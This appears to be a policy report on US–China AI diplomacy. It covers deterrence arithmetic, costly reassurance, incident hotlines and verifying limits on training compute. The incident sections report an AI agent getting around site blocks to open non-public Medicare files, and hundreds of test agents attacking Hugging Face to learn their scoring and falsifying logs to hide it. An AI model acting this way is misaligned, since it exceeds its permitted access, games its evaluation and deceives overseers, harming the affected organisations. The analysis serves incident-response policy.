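To include this fear, let *d* be the loss that a complying state expects because its rival might break out first, and assume that cheating avoids this loss. Compliance is now worth −*d* instead of zero, and the threshold becomes (*g* + *d*)/(*g* + *c*).

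| | Gain from cheating (*g*) | Cost if caught (*c*) | Fear of the rival's breakout (*d*) | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little readiness | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.60 |
| More readiness, no added fear | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0.43 |
| More readiness, some fear | 6 | 8 | 3 | 0.64 |

In the last row, the precautions double the loss from getting caught, but the agreement is still harder to enforce than it was without them. With these numbers, the precautions help only if they add less than 2.4 to the other side's fear. If *d* is greater than *c*, the threshold rises above 1 and no amount of inspection is enough.

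The strategist Thomas Schelling called the extreme case "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Jervis explains that even a peaceful state may attack when striking first brings a large advantage and war seems likely, because it thinks it will otherwise be attacked. For the same reason, a state that expected its rival to abandon a limit on AI training could break the limit first.

The best precautions therefore raise *c* without raising *d*. The power to restore an export penalty lets a state punish a cheater without giving anybody a head start in training. A reserve data centre does give a head start, so its owner would have to let the other side confirm that the chips were idle.

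### Concessions that an exploiter would not make

Inspectors can find out what a state is doing, but they learn little about its motives. A concession can reveal more. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed a theory of costly reassurance in a 2000 article and a 2005 book. According to the theory, a concession is informative only if a state that meant to exploit the other side would not make it.

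Yoder and Haynes illustrate the theory with two kinds of state:

| Outcome | Value to a benign state | Value to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits a cooperating rival | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The rival exploits it | −1 | −1 |

Benign and hostile states lose equally when a rival exploits them, but only a hostile state gives up a gain when it cooperates with a trusting one. The states meet twice, and the payoffs at the first meeting are those of the second multiplied by a number α. If α is small, a hostile state will cooperate at the first meeting to set up a bigger betrayal at the second. If α is large, even a benign state will not risk cooperating at the first meeting. For values in between, only benign states cooperate at the first meeting, so each state can tell which kind it is dealing with.

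The table shows how wide this middle range is. Let *t* be the chance that the rival is benign, and suppose that only benign rivals cooperate at the first meeting. A hostile state that pretends to be benign gives up α at that meeting, whichever kind of rival it faces, in return for a chance *t* of winning 2 at the second. It therefore stops pretending once α is above 2*t*. A benign state that cooperates gains α against a benign rival and loses α against a hostile one, so when *t* is below one half it loses α(1 − 2*t*) on average. It also has a chance *t* of winning 2 at the second meeting, so it cooperates as long as α is below 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

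If the chance that the rival is benign is one in three, α can range from 0.67 to 2. If the chance is one in ten, α has to lie between 0.20 and 0.25. This arithmetic supports Kydd's conclusion that two benign states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. But the less they trust each other, the more precisely they have to judge the size of that step. A compounding lead in AI would make this harder. If the exploited state loses 5 instead of 1, the range for a one-in-three chance shrinks to between 0.18 and 0.22.

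One easy concession for the United States or China would be to declare that humans must keep control of AI. A government planning to race could sign that declaration today, so its rival would learn almost nothing about its intentions from the signature.

A bigger concession would be to suspend the country's largest training run for three months and let foreign inspectors confirm that the chips are idle. A government bent on winning the race would give up three months of its lead, while one that only wanted to be safe might accept the risk of falling three months behind if it could catch up. But a state with a second, hidden data centre could make the same offer while giving up little. The pause is informative only if inspectors have a fair chance of finding the hidden site, so this kind of reassurance depends on verification.

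The most drastic of the three offers would be to destroy most of the country's advanced chips. This would be extremely convincing, because no government that hoped to dominate its rival would do it. But a frightened government wouldn't do it either, because it could not recover if its rival kept building.

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's theory on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. For each game, they paired players at random and gave each player either benign or hostile payoffs. Players knew their own payoffs and the chance that their partner was benign (one in three, one in two or two in three). Each game had two rounds, and the stakes of the first ranged from a fifth to twice those of the second. After seeing their partner's first move, players guessed whether the partner was benign or hostile, earning 50 cents if correct, and then played the second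 round for up to a dollar.

The theory predicted the direction of the results well. When the first-round stakes were lowest, benign players made less than 60% of the cooperative moves. At the highest stakes they made nearly 85%, so a cooperative move was stronger evidence that the player was benign. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes had been intermediate.

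Benign pairs cooperated much less than the theory predicted. With all levels of trust combined, their highest rate of cooperation was just over 40%. With two-in-three odds, it peaked at 54%, under conditions where the theory predicted 100%. With one-in-three odds, benign pairs ended in conflict 60% to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

The caution also cost the players money. In one set of games with good odds, players earned an average of 91 cents by cooperating in the first round and 65 cents by defecting. Benign players who defected when cooperation would have paid better also judged their partners correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

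Offensive realists in international relations theory hold that states cannot know each other's intentions and must assume the worst. Yoder and Haynes conclude that this is a fair description of how some people behave but poor advice for a rational state. A well-judged concession on AI could therefore fail just because the officials who assess it in the other government are pessimists. The experiment used students playing for a dollar, which is weak evidence about governments, and experienced officials may reason better. But officials also face a harder judgment, because the students knew the exact odds that their partner was benign and no government knows this about its rival.

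### Small steps with retaliation in reserve

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT) as a way for two governments to begin reducing tensions when they trust each other too little to bargain. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) explains that one state starts alone with a conciliatory step, small and reversible enough to leave its security intact but large and clear enough to convince the rival that something has changed. If the rival answers with a comparable step, the first state takes a bigger one. If the rival does nothing, the first state can reverse its step with little loss. If the rival exploits the step, the first state retaliates but leaves the offer open.

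The state announces each step beforehand so the rival does not mistake it for weakness or an accident. *Unilateral Initiatives*, an essay from the 1960s, adds that the announcement should reach the rival's public if possible. It also rules out demanding a matching concession, though the state may hope for one. A demand would presumably make the gesture look like an opening bid.

Lindskold (1979), in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, tested the strategy on 96 people, half of them women. Each played three blocks of a game against a simulated opponent. In the first block, which had ten trials, the opponent cooperated half the time. In the second, some subjects met an opponent that announced a conciliatory strategy and carried it out, with some retaliation. For the others, the opponent kept cooperating half the time and announced nothing. In the last block, every opponent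 cooperated on every trial, whatever the subject did.

Lindskold also varied who moved first, because a state that makes the first concession gives its rival a chance to exploit it. Subjects who met the GRIT opponent cooperated more than the others, whether they chose before it, after it or at the same time. They still cooperated more in the last block, when they could have exploited the opponent without retaliation. This is encouraging, but the GRIT opponent differed from the other in several ways. It announced its plans, acted on them and punished exploitation, so it is unclear from the comparison which of these mattered. Unlike governments, the subjects also did not have to reassure generals or consult allies.

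The best-known case outside the laboratory began on 10 June 1963, when John F. Kennedy announced in a speech at American University in Washington that the United States would hold no more nuclear tests in the atmosphere as long as other states held none. The Soviet Union reciprocated, and a treaty banning such tests followed that summer. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called the episode "the Kennedy experiment" and saw it as a real-world test of the theory that one side's gestures can start a chain of concessions. The Belfer Center agrees that the strategy worked, but thinks Etzioni missed further steps under Lyndon Johnson. Over the whole period, the two countries also reduced their production of nuclear material for weapons, defence budgets and front-line troops in Central Europe.

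The halt may not have brought about the treaty. In the same speech, Kennedy announced that American, British and Soviet officials would discuss a test ban in Moscow in July, as Time's *Foreign Relations* reported that month. Soviet leaders had therefore agreed to negotiate before they heard about the halt. The Cuban missile crisis eight months earlier had badly frightened both governments, and might have led to a treaty without any gesture. The halt also required little sacrifice, because the United States had finished a long series of atmospheric tests the previous November. A hostile government in the same position could have made this gesture too, so by Kydd's reasoning it revealed little about American motives.

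The chain of concessions was also fragile. Etzioni himself says it stalled that autumn because the administration thought Western hopes were running too high, West Germany objected and an election year was coming. Bunn (1990) observes in *Arms Control's Enduring Worth* that the only arms restraint from 1963 and 1964 to survive was the one in a signed and ratified treaty. He adds that a rival can misread unilateral steps. When the Soviet Union was withdrawing divisions from Europe around 1990, Western observers could not tell what it was doing with their equipment. A treaty with exact numbers and inspections would have made that easier to check. GRIT may be a good way to begin, but it gives both sides few firm commitments to rely on when the political mood changes.

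### Whether agreements lull democracies

According to the lulling hypothesis, a long-standing worry, voters and legislators in a democracy relax and stop paying for defence once their government signs an agreement, while an authoritarian rival, which has no such voters, keeps building. If this is right, dialogue can destroy readiness even when the government means to keep both.

*Superpower Arms Control* (Carnesale and Haass, 1987), which the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned, used case studies of American-Soviet negotiations to test common claims, including the claim that agreements lulled the United States into spending less on defence. Foreign Affairs summed up the book's evidence on that claim as "quite the contrary".

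The politics of ratification partly explain why concessions and precautions can undermine each other. After Richard Nixon signed the first strategic arms agreements with Moscow in 1972, his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told Congress he could support them only if lawmakers also paid for new weapons, including the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Bunn, who defends arms control, concedes that negotiators often justify new weapons as bargaining chips. James Cameron describes Cold War arms control as one part of an American strategy for preventing war that also included the commitment to defend allies. Officials who saw it that way had no reason to treat a treaty as a substitute for defence.

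Trachtenberg (2021), in *Overselling and Underperforming*, argues that the United States cut its nuclear arsenal under successive treaties and then often failed to modernise what was left, while Moscow deployed more advanced forces and evaded or broke its commitments. This contradicts Carnesale and Haass less directly than it seems to, because they wrote in 1987, before the largest cuts, and a country can spend more on defence in total while neglecting particular weapons.

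However, the treaties are hard to blame for the neglect. American military spending fell in real terms in the early 1970s, at the height of détente, but the United States was also leaving Vietnam. Much of the delay in modernising nuclear weapons came after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. In both periods the United States had good reasons to spend less, with or without an agreement.

Cold War evidence is stronger for the opposite effect, in which officials promise new weapons to win support at home for an agreement. This protects readiness but gives the rival something new to fear. Bessent did much the same when he paired the Shenzhen understanding on military AI with a promise of chip restrictions. The promise may have helped him with sceptics in Washington, but officials in Beijing could also hear it.

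## Incident channels and other confidence-building measures

In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed on an incident channel, which they intend to use to warn each other of serious AI accidents and attacks. The Greek technology site Infocom (2026) noted that the White House gave no date for it to open. In November, Bessent was still describing the channel as a work in progress, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

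Connecting two offices is fairly easy, but it is harder to get accurate information to the sending office in time and to get a reply from the receiving office.

### From a developer's logs to a foreign ministry

Before anyone can report an incident, somebody has to notice it. When an incident involves an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, such as browsing websites and running code, its developer usually has the best record of what it did. But that record helps only if staff look at the logs, and neither government has published a requirement that they do so. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that almost all Chinese developers' models are open. This creates a further problem for those developers because anyone can download an open model and run it elsewhere, so its developer may learn of an accident from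 the news.

Victims can also report incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes systems that accept reports from users and injured parties as well as companies. But a Chinese hospital that found an American AI agent in its network would have no obvious American office to contact.

Next, the developer has to tell its own government. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. No American federal law specifically requires this, according to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, though some states have passed reporting laws. In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, companies promised to find and fix safety problems, but not to tell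 a regulator or meet any deadline. Trump's new "Super Intelligence Force" is working on reporting mechanisms but cannot impose them itself.

China's government has more power over its companies than the US government does, but it divides responsibility among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and other bodies. Lee and Hedlin add that many of the best technical people work at private research institutes, which cannot demand a company's internal records. Chinese officials who have the right to be told about an incident may therefore struggle to assess it, while the United States has officials who might be able to assess one but no rule entitling them to hear about it.

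Officials then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report abroad. The experts who spoke to VOA gave different answers. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She said an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. The two governments have not published a threshold.

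Each side needs a designated office to send the message, but neither has publicly named one. Triolo said the office would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in an existing AI safety institute. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh suggest the State Department for the US, supported by the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, and the foreign ministry for China, supported by the internet regulator. They prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are more likely to break down in a political dispute. The testing centre has an annual budget of only $15 million, according to Lee and Hedlin.

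The two offices also have to be staffed by people with similar expertise. At the Geneva talks in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the discussion drifted into politics and trade as a result. With the same mismatch on an incident line, an engineer would have to explain a software exploit to a diplomat during the attack.

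Finally, the receiving office has to confirm that the message is genuine and answer it. AI makes voices and documents easy to forge, so an official cannot rely on recognising a counterpart's voice on the phone. On the Moscow-Washington hotline of 1963, each government encrypted its messages with tapes that its embassy had delivered to the other side in advance. The AI channel has no published authentication procedure and no agreed deadline for replies.

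### The Medicare portal: 84 days from intrusion to email

An incident in June 2026 between an OpenAI agent and a friendly government tested these steps. OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model to research public spending on medicines. When an Australian Medicare statistics site repeatedly blocked the model, it got around the blocks and opened non-public files, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the agency the model had found a way to make the server run the model's instructions without an account or password.

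| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | Agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing old activity | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency in charge | 84 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Agency tells Australia's cyber intelligence service | 89 |
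| 22 September | Agency first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |

The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI said the material included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Services Australia said the agent had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still checking when Tom's Hardware reported on the case.

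More than two thirds of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew about the intrusion. No hotline would have shortened that part of the delay. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack in July had prompted the company to review earlier training and testing.

OpenAI then took almost four more weeks to tell the agency. It said it had wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A short first notice, followed later by the details, would have solved this. On 16 September the company published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, which puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track". Security concerns can justify a delay in publishing such a case, but they are a poor reason for not telling the victim.

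Australia's government was slow too. Its staff checked the inbox only once a day, and after reading the warning, officials took eleven days to ask OpenAI for more information. They had reason to doubt the warning, because Katy Gallagher, the minister for the public service, said the inbox was prone to receiving hoaxes.

A reporting deadline would have helped only if it ran from the right moment. *Incident reporting*, a proposal for notices between governments, sets a limit of 48 hours from the incident. OpenAI would have missed that by 82 days, and for most of that time it did not know about the incident. A deadline that ran from discovery would have been fairer, but it would have rewarded companies for not looking for incidents, so it would have to come with a duty to check the logs of agents with internet access.

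### If the victim had been Chinese

The attack on Hugging Face was larger and looked much more hostile. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), it ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in an August report that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test they were taking was scored. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

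If they had attacked ModelScope, a similar platform run by the Chinese company Alibaba, its engineers would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders covering their tracks, much as they would in a foreign intelligence operation. Chinese officials would have had little reason to guess that the intruders were trying to find out how an exam was marked.

For nine days after the attack began, Washington could not have sent a useful warning, because OpenAI had not yet connected the attack to its own agents. China would have had to ask first, so the channel would have to carry questions as well as warnings. The American office that received the question would need the authority, which it lacks today, to make every major developer search its logs within hours.

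Once OpenAI had identified its agents, the United States would have had to convince China that the attack was an accident, which a guilty government would also claim. The American office could have made its account more believable by giving the attack's start and end times, the addresses of the machines involved and the accounts the agents had used, which ModelScope could have compared with its own records. The falsified logs would have made this harder. The office would also have had to confirm that OpenAI had stopped the agents, since an apology would probably have meant little to China while the intrusion continued.

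OpenAI would hesitate to share more, because explaining how the agents escaped would show a rival what they could do and where American safeguards were weak. Triolo told VOA that the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. One reasonable rule would be to tell the victim everything that happened on its own systems and as little as possible about the model.

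Elmgren and Koh would keep arguments over attribution out of the channel and handle a state's clearly hostile acts elsewhere. This would protect the channel from accusations. But the ModelScope engineers could not know which kind of incident they were facing until someone answered, so the channel would still have to accept questions about incidents that might turn out to be hostile.

The two incidents also show how much depends on the threshold. Besides Triolo's and Chan's suggestions, Elmgren and Koh propose setting it at a danger to life or property that "requires an urgent large-scale response". *Incident reporting* uses numerical thresholds, such as losses of more than $200,000.

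| Proposed trigger | Medicare portal | Attack on ModelScope |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gains unauthorised access (Triolo) | Yes | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | No | Only if the losses were large |
| Danger that needs an urgent large-scale response (Elmgren and Koh) | No | Arguable |
| Death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or serious trouble in critical infrastructure for over an hour (*Incident reporting*) | Probably not | Probably, once clean-up costs count |

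Only Triolo's trigger clearly covers both cases, but it could also produce many trivial notices. There should probably be more than one threshold, with a low one for a routine written notice between technical offices and a very high one for waking a president. Elmgren and Koh similarly propose three tiers, and they want regular exchanges outside emergencies so that staff on both sides stay in practice.

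### What the Cold War lines did

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 because messages had travelled dangerously slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet ambassador later recalled that a messenger collected his telegrams, and embassy staff could only pray the man wouldn't stop to chat with a girl on the way. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, tells this story and notes that leaders later used the line to try to calm crises, including the Six-Day War of 1967 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The line carried typed text, which gave leaders an exact record and left interpreters less room for error, and operators tested it every hour.

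The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents between the United States and the Soviet Union was closer to what an AI channel would do than the hotline between them was. The agreement required both governments to report specific events, including accidents with nuclear weapons and certain planned missile launches, while the hotline was for leaders who already knew they had a crisis.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules of conduct for American and Soviet warships, which had been harassing each other, sometimes to the point of collision. The rules included not aiming guns at each other's ships, and naval officers from both sides met every year to review incidents. A US commission on AI and national security later proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems, and the Chinese senior colonel Zhou Bo has praised the 1972 agreement as a model for managing the rivalry between the US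 and China, according to Ruhl.

The agreement would transfer well to drone ships, but less well to software. A captain could identify another ship by its flag, but an agent inside a server shows no sign of who it belongs to. A comparable rule for AI might require developers to give agents under test a mark that victims could recognise and trace. The mark would not help if an agent learned to remove it, and the falsified logs at Hugging Face suggest that one might.

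In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which operate around the clock and exchange standard written notices about missile launches and other treaty matters. Most of these notices are routine, which is probably an advantage, because regular use keeps the staff practised and the equipment working. Elmgren and Koh note that a State Department official directs the American centre, with a senior military officer as deputy. They suggest an AI centre with the same structure, whose deputy would come from the government's AI testing body.

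The centres are a better model for AI than the hotline because they can receive a notice without a leader having to take a call. They have also proved durable. After Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. It is hard to say how much any of these lines contributed to peace. Ruhl concedes that most crisis messages are secret and that nobody can know what would have happened without the hotline.

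### Why China has left calls unanswered

After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off the coast of South Carolina on 4 February 2023, Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, a line the two countries had set up for crises. The Chinese military did not connect the call, according to Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the older Beijing-Washington hotline also went unanswered after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided near Hainan in 2001.

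China refused partly to send a message. A government that considers itself the injured party may think that a prompt, friendly conversation would let the other side off too lightly. An article in China-US Focus states the objection more broadly, saying that China cannot accept an American approach of "first creating a crisis or risk and then demanding crisis management". On this view, a reliable hotline makes it safer for the United States to fly spy planes near China, so China keeps those flights risky by not answering.

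Some silences have procedural or bureaucratic causes. Elmgren and Koh point out that the telephone link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which is a long time during a cyberattack. According to the Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, decision-making under Xi is highly centralised and officials are reluctant to pass bad news upward. The officer who hears the phone may have no authority to answer it, and American leaders may misread the delay.

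But China has not always refused. In 2020 American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack, and Mark Milley, the top US general, reportedly used the link to reassure his counterpart. China had an obvious interest in hearing him, as it would if an American AI agent were about to damage Chinese power stations and Washington could explain how to stop it.

The ModelScope case would be harder because China would be the injured party, as it was in the Belgrade embassy bombing. An American official who telephoned might get no answer. A written notice would be more likely to help, because Chinese engineers could use the technical details even if their leaders refused to talk.

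A channel can be interrupted even if it meets regularly. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose modeling a standing dialogue on the US and Chinese militaries' maritime safety talks. They argue that such dialogues last when they are regular and narrow and benefit both sides. But China cancelled a round of the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The talks later resumed, so a dialogue of this kind can recover from a crisis, but it may not be available during one.

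### Testing methods, training notices, exercises and statements

The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects would show each side which risks the other fears and how seriously it tests for them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that results from the Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks were similar to his company's. An American official who knew this would have less reason to assume that Chinese warnings about AI were only a tactic.

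The exchange could also leak a lot of sensitive information. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may list the hard steps, and detailed results would show what a country's best model can do. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes nontechnical subjects as safer, such as risk management frameworks, definitions of dangerous capabilities and lessons from running a safety institute. The two sides could therefore compare how they design and check a test without sharing its questions or scores.

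Kimmel's survey suggests where talks might begin. He asked seven former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six people involved in AI safety or unofficial dialogues, to rate twelve possible topics. The risk that AI could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons had one of the highest combined scores for feasibility and value. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. Because the survey covered only thirteen people, chosen largely through Kimmel's own contacts, its results are little more than informed opinion.

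Testing exchanges would probably not survive a serious crisis. Either side could easily suspend them, because neither would suffer immediately if they stopped. China even broke off climate talks after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022.

Notice of large training runs would reveal that a powerful model was coming and roughly when. Ruhl compares it to notice of a missile launch, but the comparison is limited because radar and satellites can confirm a launch, while a government could not confirm a training run without some form of data-centre inspection. Notice could also leak a developer's schedule and how much compute it has, and a frightened rival might respond by speeding up.

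When Ruhl wrote in 2024, an order from Biden required American companies to tell the US government about such training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The government might now have to pass on information that it had no right to collect. In a crisis, these notices would probably stop sooner than missile notices, because training takes months and a missed notice would not make anyone fear an attack within the hour.

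In a joint exercise, officials from both sides work through an invented incident. They learn who makes decisions on the other side and how long that takes, and they may find that the two offices use the same word for different things. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, draws on a tabletop exercise that covered incident response and crisis management. The ModelScope case would suit a joint exercise because it already supplies most of the facts, and neither side would have to reveal a new weakness. Participants could still reveal how slowly their own government responds, or what it would treat as an attack. A government would cancel the next exercise in a crisis, but officials who had taken part in the last one would still know whom to contact.

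Statements on human control disclose no sensitive information, and they survive crises because they have no meetings or staff to suspend, but they also reveal little. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that neither side's policy in the 2024 nuclear statement depended on the other's, and that the two governments had negotiated only when and how to announce it. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls it the two leaders' first substantive joint statement on AI's national-security risks. Sullivan was Biden's national security adviser, so he is defending his own work, but the statement gives officials in either country something to cite against a colleague who wants to automate nuclear launch.

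A vague promise can become a new source of complaints. In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed not to support hacking to steal trade secrets with the intent of helping their own companies. Kimmel calls this agreement short-lived and unenforceable, since neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

### Whether this is all cheap talk

Sceptics can reasonably object that a rival gives up almost nothing by adopting these measures, so by Kydd's reasoning its participation reveals little about its long-term aims. As Kimmel acknowledges, a government bent on winning the race might even welcome them as a way to look responsible or delay binding rules.

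An incident channel has the more modest purpose of establishing whether a particular event was intended. Two hostile states can both want to avoid fighting over an accident. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that when the sender's and receiver's interests overlap enough, messages can convey information even if sending them has no direct effect on either side's payoff.

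To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Chinese officials find an intrusion and think there is a 50% chance that it was deliberate. The United States would call it an accident 90% of the time if it was one, and 60% of the time if it was an attack, because an attacker might lie. After such a message, the officials' estimate of the chance of an attack should fall to 40%, a small improvement that may not change anyone's decision.

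If the message contains details the victim can check, and only 10% of attackers would supply them, the chance falls to 10%. Even an untrustworthy sender can lower the chance, but only by saying something that an attacker would find hard to fake or would prefer to hide.

A channel that opens before companies have to report incidents could make an accident look more like an attack. With the same numbers, if the channel exists and the United States sends nothing, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate rises from 50% to 80%, because an innocent government would usually have sent a message. But the United States might be silent only because OpenAI had not yet checked its logs. Elmgren and Koh accept that poor information at home could cause confusion, but think the risks are growing too fast to wait. Their case is stronger if both governments agree from the start that silence is not evidence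 of intent, and that either side may ask a question and expect at least an acknowledgement within hours.

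## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Two hostile governments can run an incident channel without inspections, but if they agreed to limit AI training, each would want proof that the other was complying. That proof would have to come from inside data centres that hold some of a country's most valuable secrets.

### The transparency-security trade-off

Two rivals in an arms race could usually save money by agreeing to keep the same balance with fewer weapons, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out that a state can remove the fear of cheating, which people often give as the reason, by letting inspectors go wherever they like.

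Inspectors also see things they didn't come to check. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles also learns where the guards stand and which of the permitted weapons are in poor condition. Monitoring must therefore be thorough enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If inspectors need enough access to catch 60% of violations, but the inspected side can safely allow only enough to catch 50%, no agreement is possible, even if both governments want one.

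Iraq shows how badly this can go wrong. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide a weapons programme, so inspectors had good reason to enter them. But he also lived in them, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

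Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could see it, so nobody had to admit inspectors. Military aircraft could come from the same factories as civil ones, and only inspectors could have told what those factories were doing. Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have discovered its low stocks of war material, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

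In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them at its own plants. The two sides reached agreement in 1987 after American officials found a narrower method. A sensor at a missile factory would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

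According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these three cases account for almost 40% of all the world's arming in the past two centuries, so the trade-off evidently matters. But it is easier to identify afterwards than to measure in advance. The Soviet military had long insisted that inspections were too dangerous. That objection lost its force once the Politburo decided that the generals were mainly protecting their own waste and incompetence. Some of the change was in the leaders' judgement rather than in what inspectors could have learned.

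A data centre is easy to spot, but it is hard to tell from the outside what it is being used for. Governments would want to preserve its civilian uses while limiting the dangerous ones, a dilemma that Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, find in almost all technology. The chips an inspector wants to examine also hold the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

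### A ceiling on training compute

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody will use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described that figure as a common trigger for extra regulatory scrutiny. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second and might average 40% of that during training. A training run at the limit would therefore occupy about 32,000 such chips for 90 days.

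Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' job into four claims to confirm:

- the declared chips did the work their owner says they did;
- that work obeyed the rule;
- the same chips did no other large job on the side;
- the country has no other large collection of chips.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that the government being inspected has physical access to its own chips and might spend billions of dollars on evading the checks. This assumption sets a high bar for verification, but it is the right one for an agreement between great powers. A state could easily accept 20% slower training to fool an electricity meter, whereas a company would hesitate.

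### Counting chips and looking for hidden ones

Each country would begin by listing its AI chips and the buildings that house them. Inspectors would visit and count a random sample, and cameras and guarded exits would stop chips from leaving between visits. Scher and Thiergart think governments could do this within a year or two. These checks would reveal missing chips, but a government could evade them by leaving some chips off its list. The list would expose little about AI models, though the other side could use it to choose targets for an attack. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

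New AI chips are easier to track than old ones because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. Belfield adds that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the controlled goods in the nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But millions of AI chips are already in use, and no central authority has tracked them from the start.

A chip can also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Someone cheating can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away but cannot make it look closer. They could, however, extract the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies and put it in another device at the declared address. Scher and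 Thiergart doubted that existing chips would protect the key against a state, and in 2024 they estimated that location checks needed two to four more years of work.

There has been some progress since then. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that manufacturers could enable secure, automatic location checks with a firmware update. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to require location checks on exported American AI chips. Researchers are also trying to recognise individual chips, the subject of *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026). This could make it harder to use one device to answer a location check meant for another. But the bill targets smuggling, and a government may be able to evade checks that would catch a smuggler.

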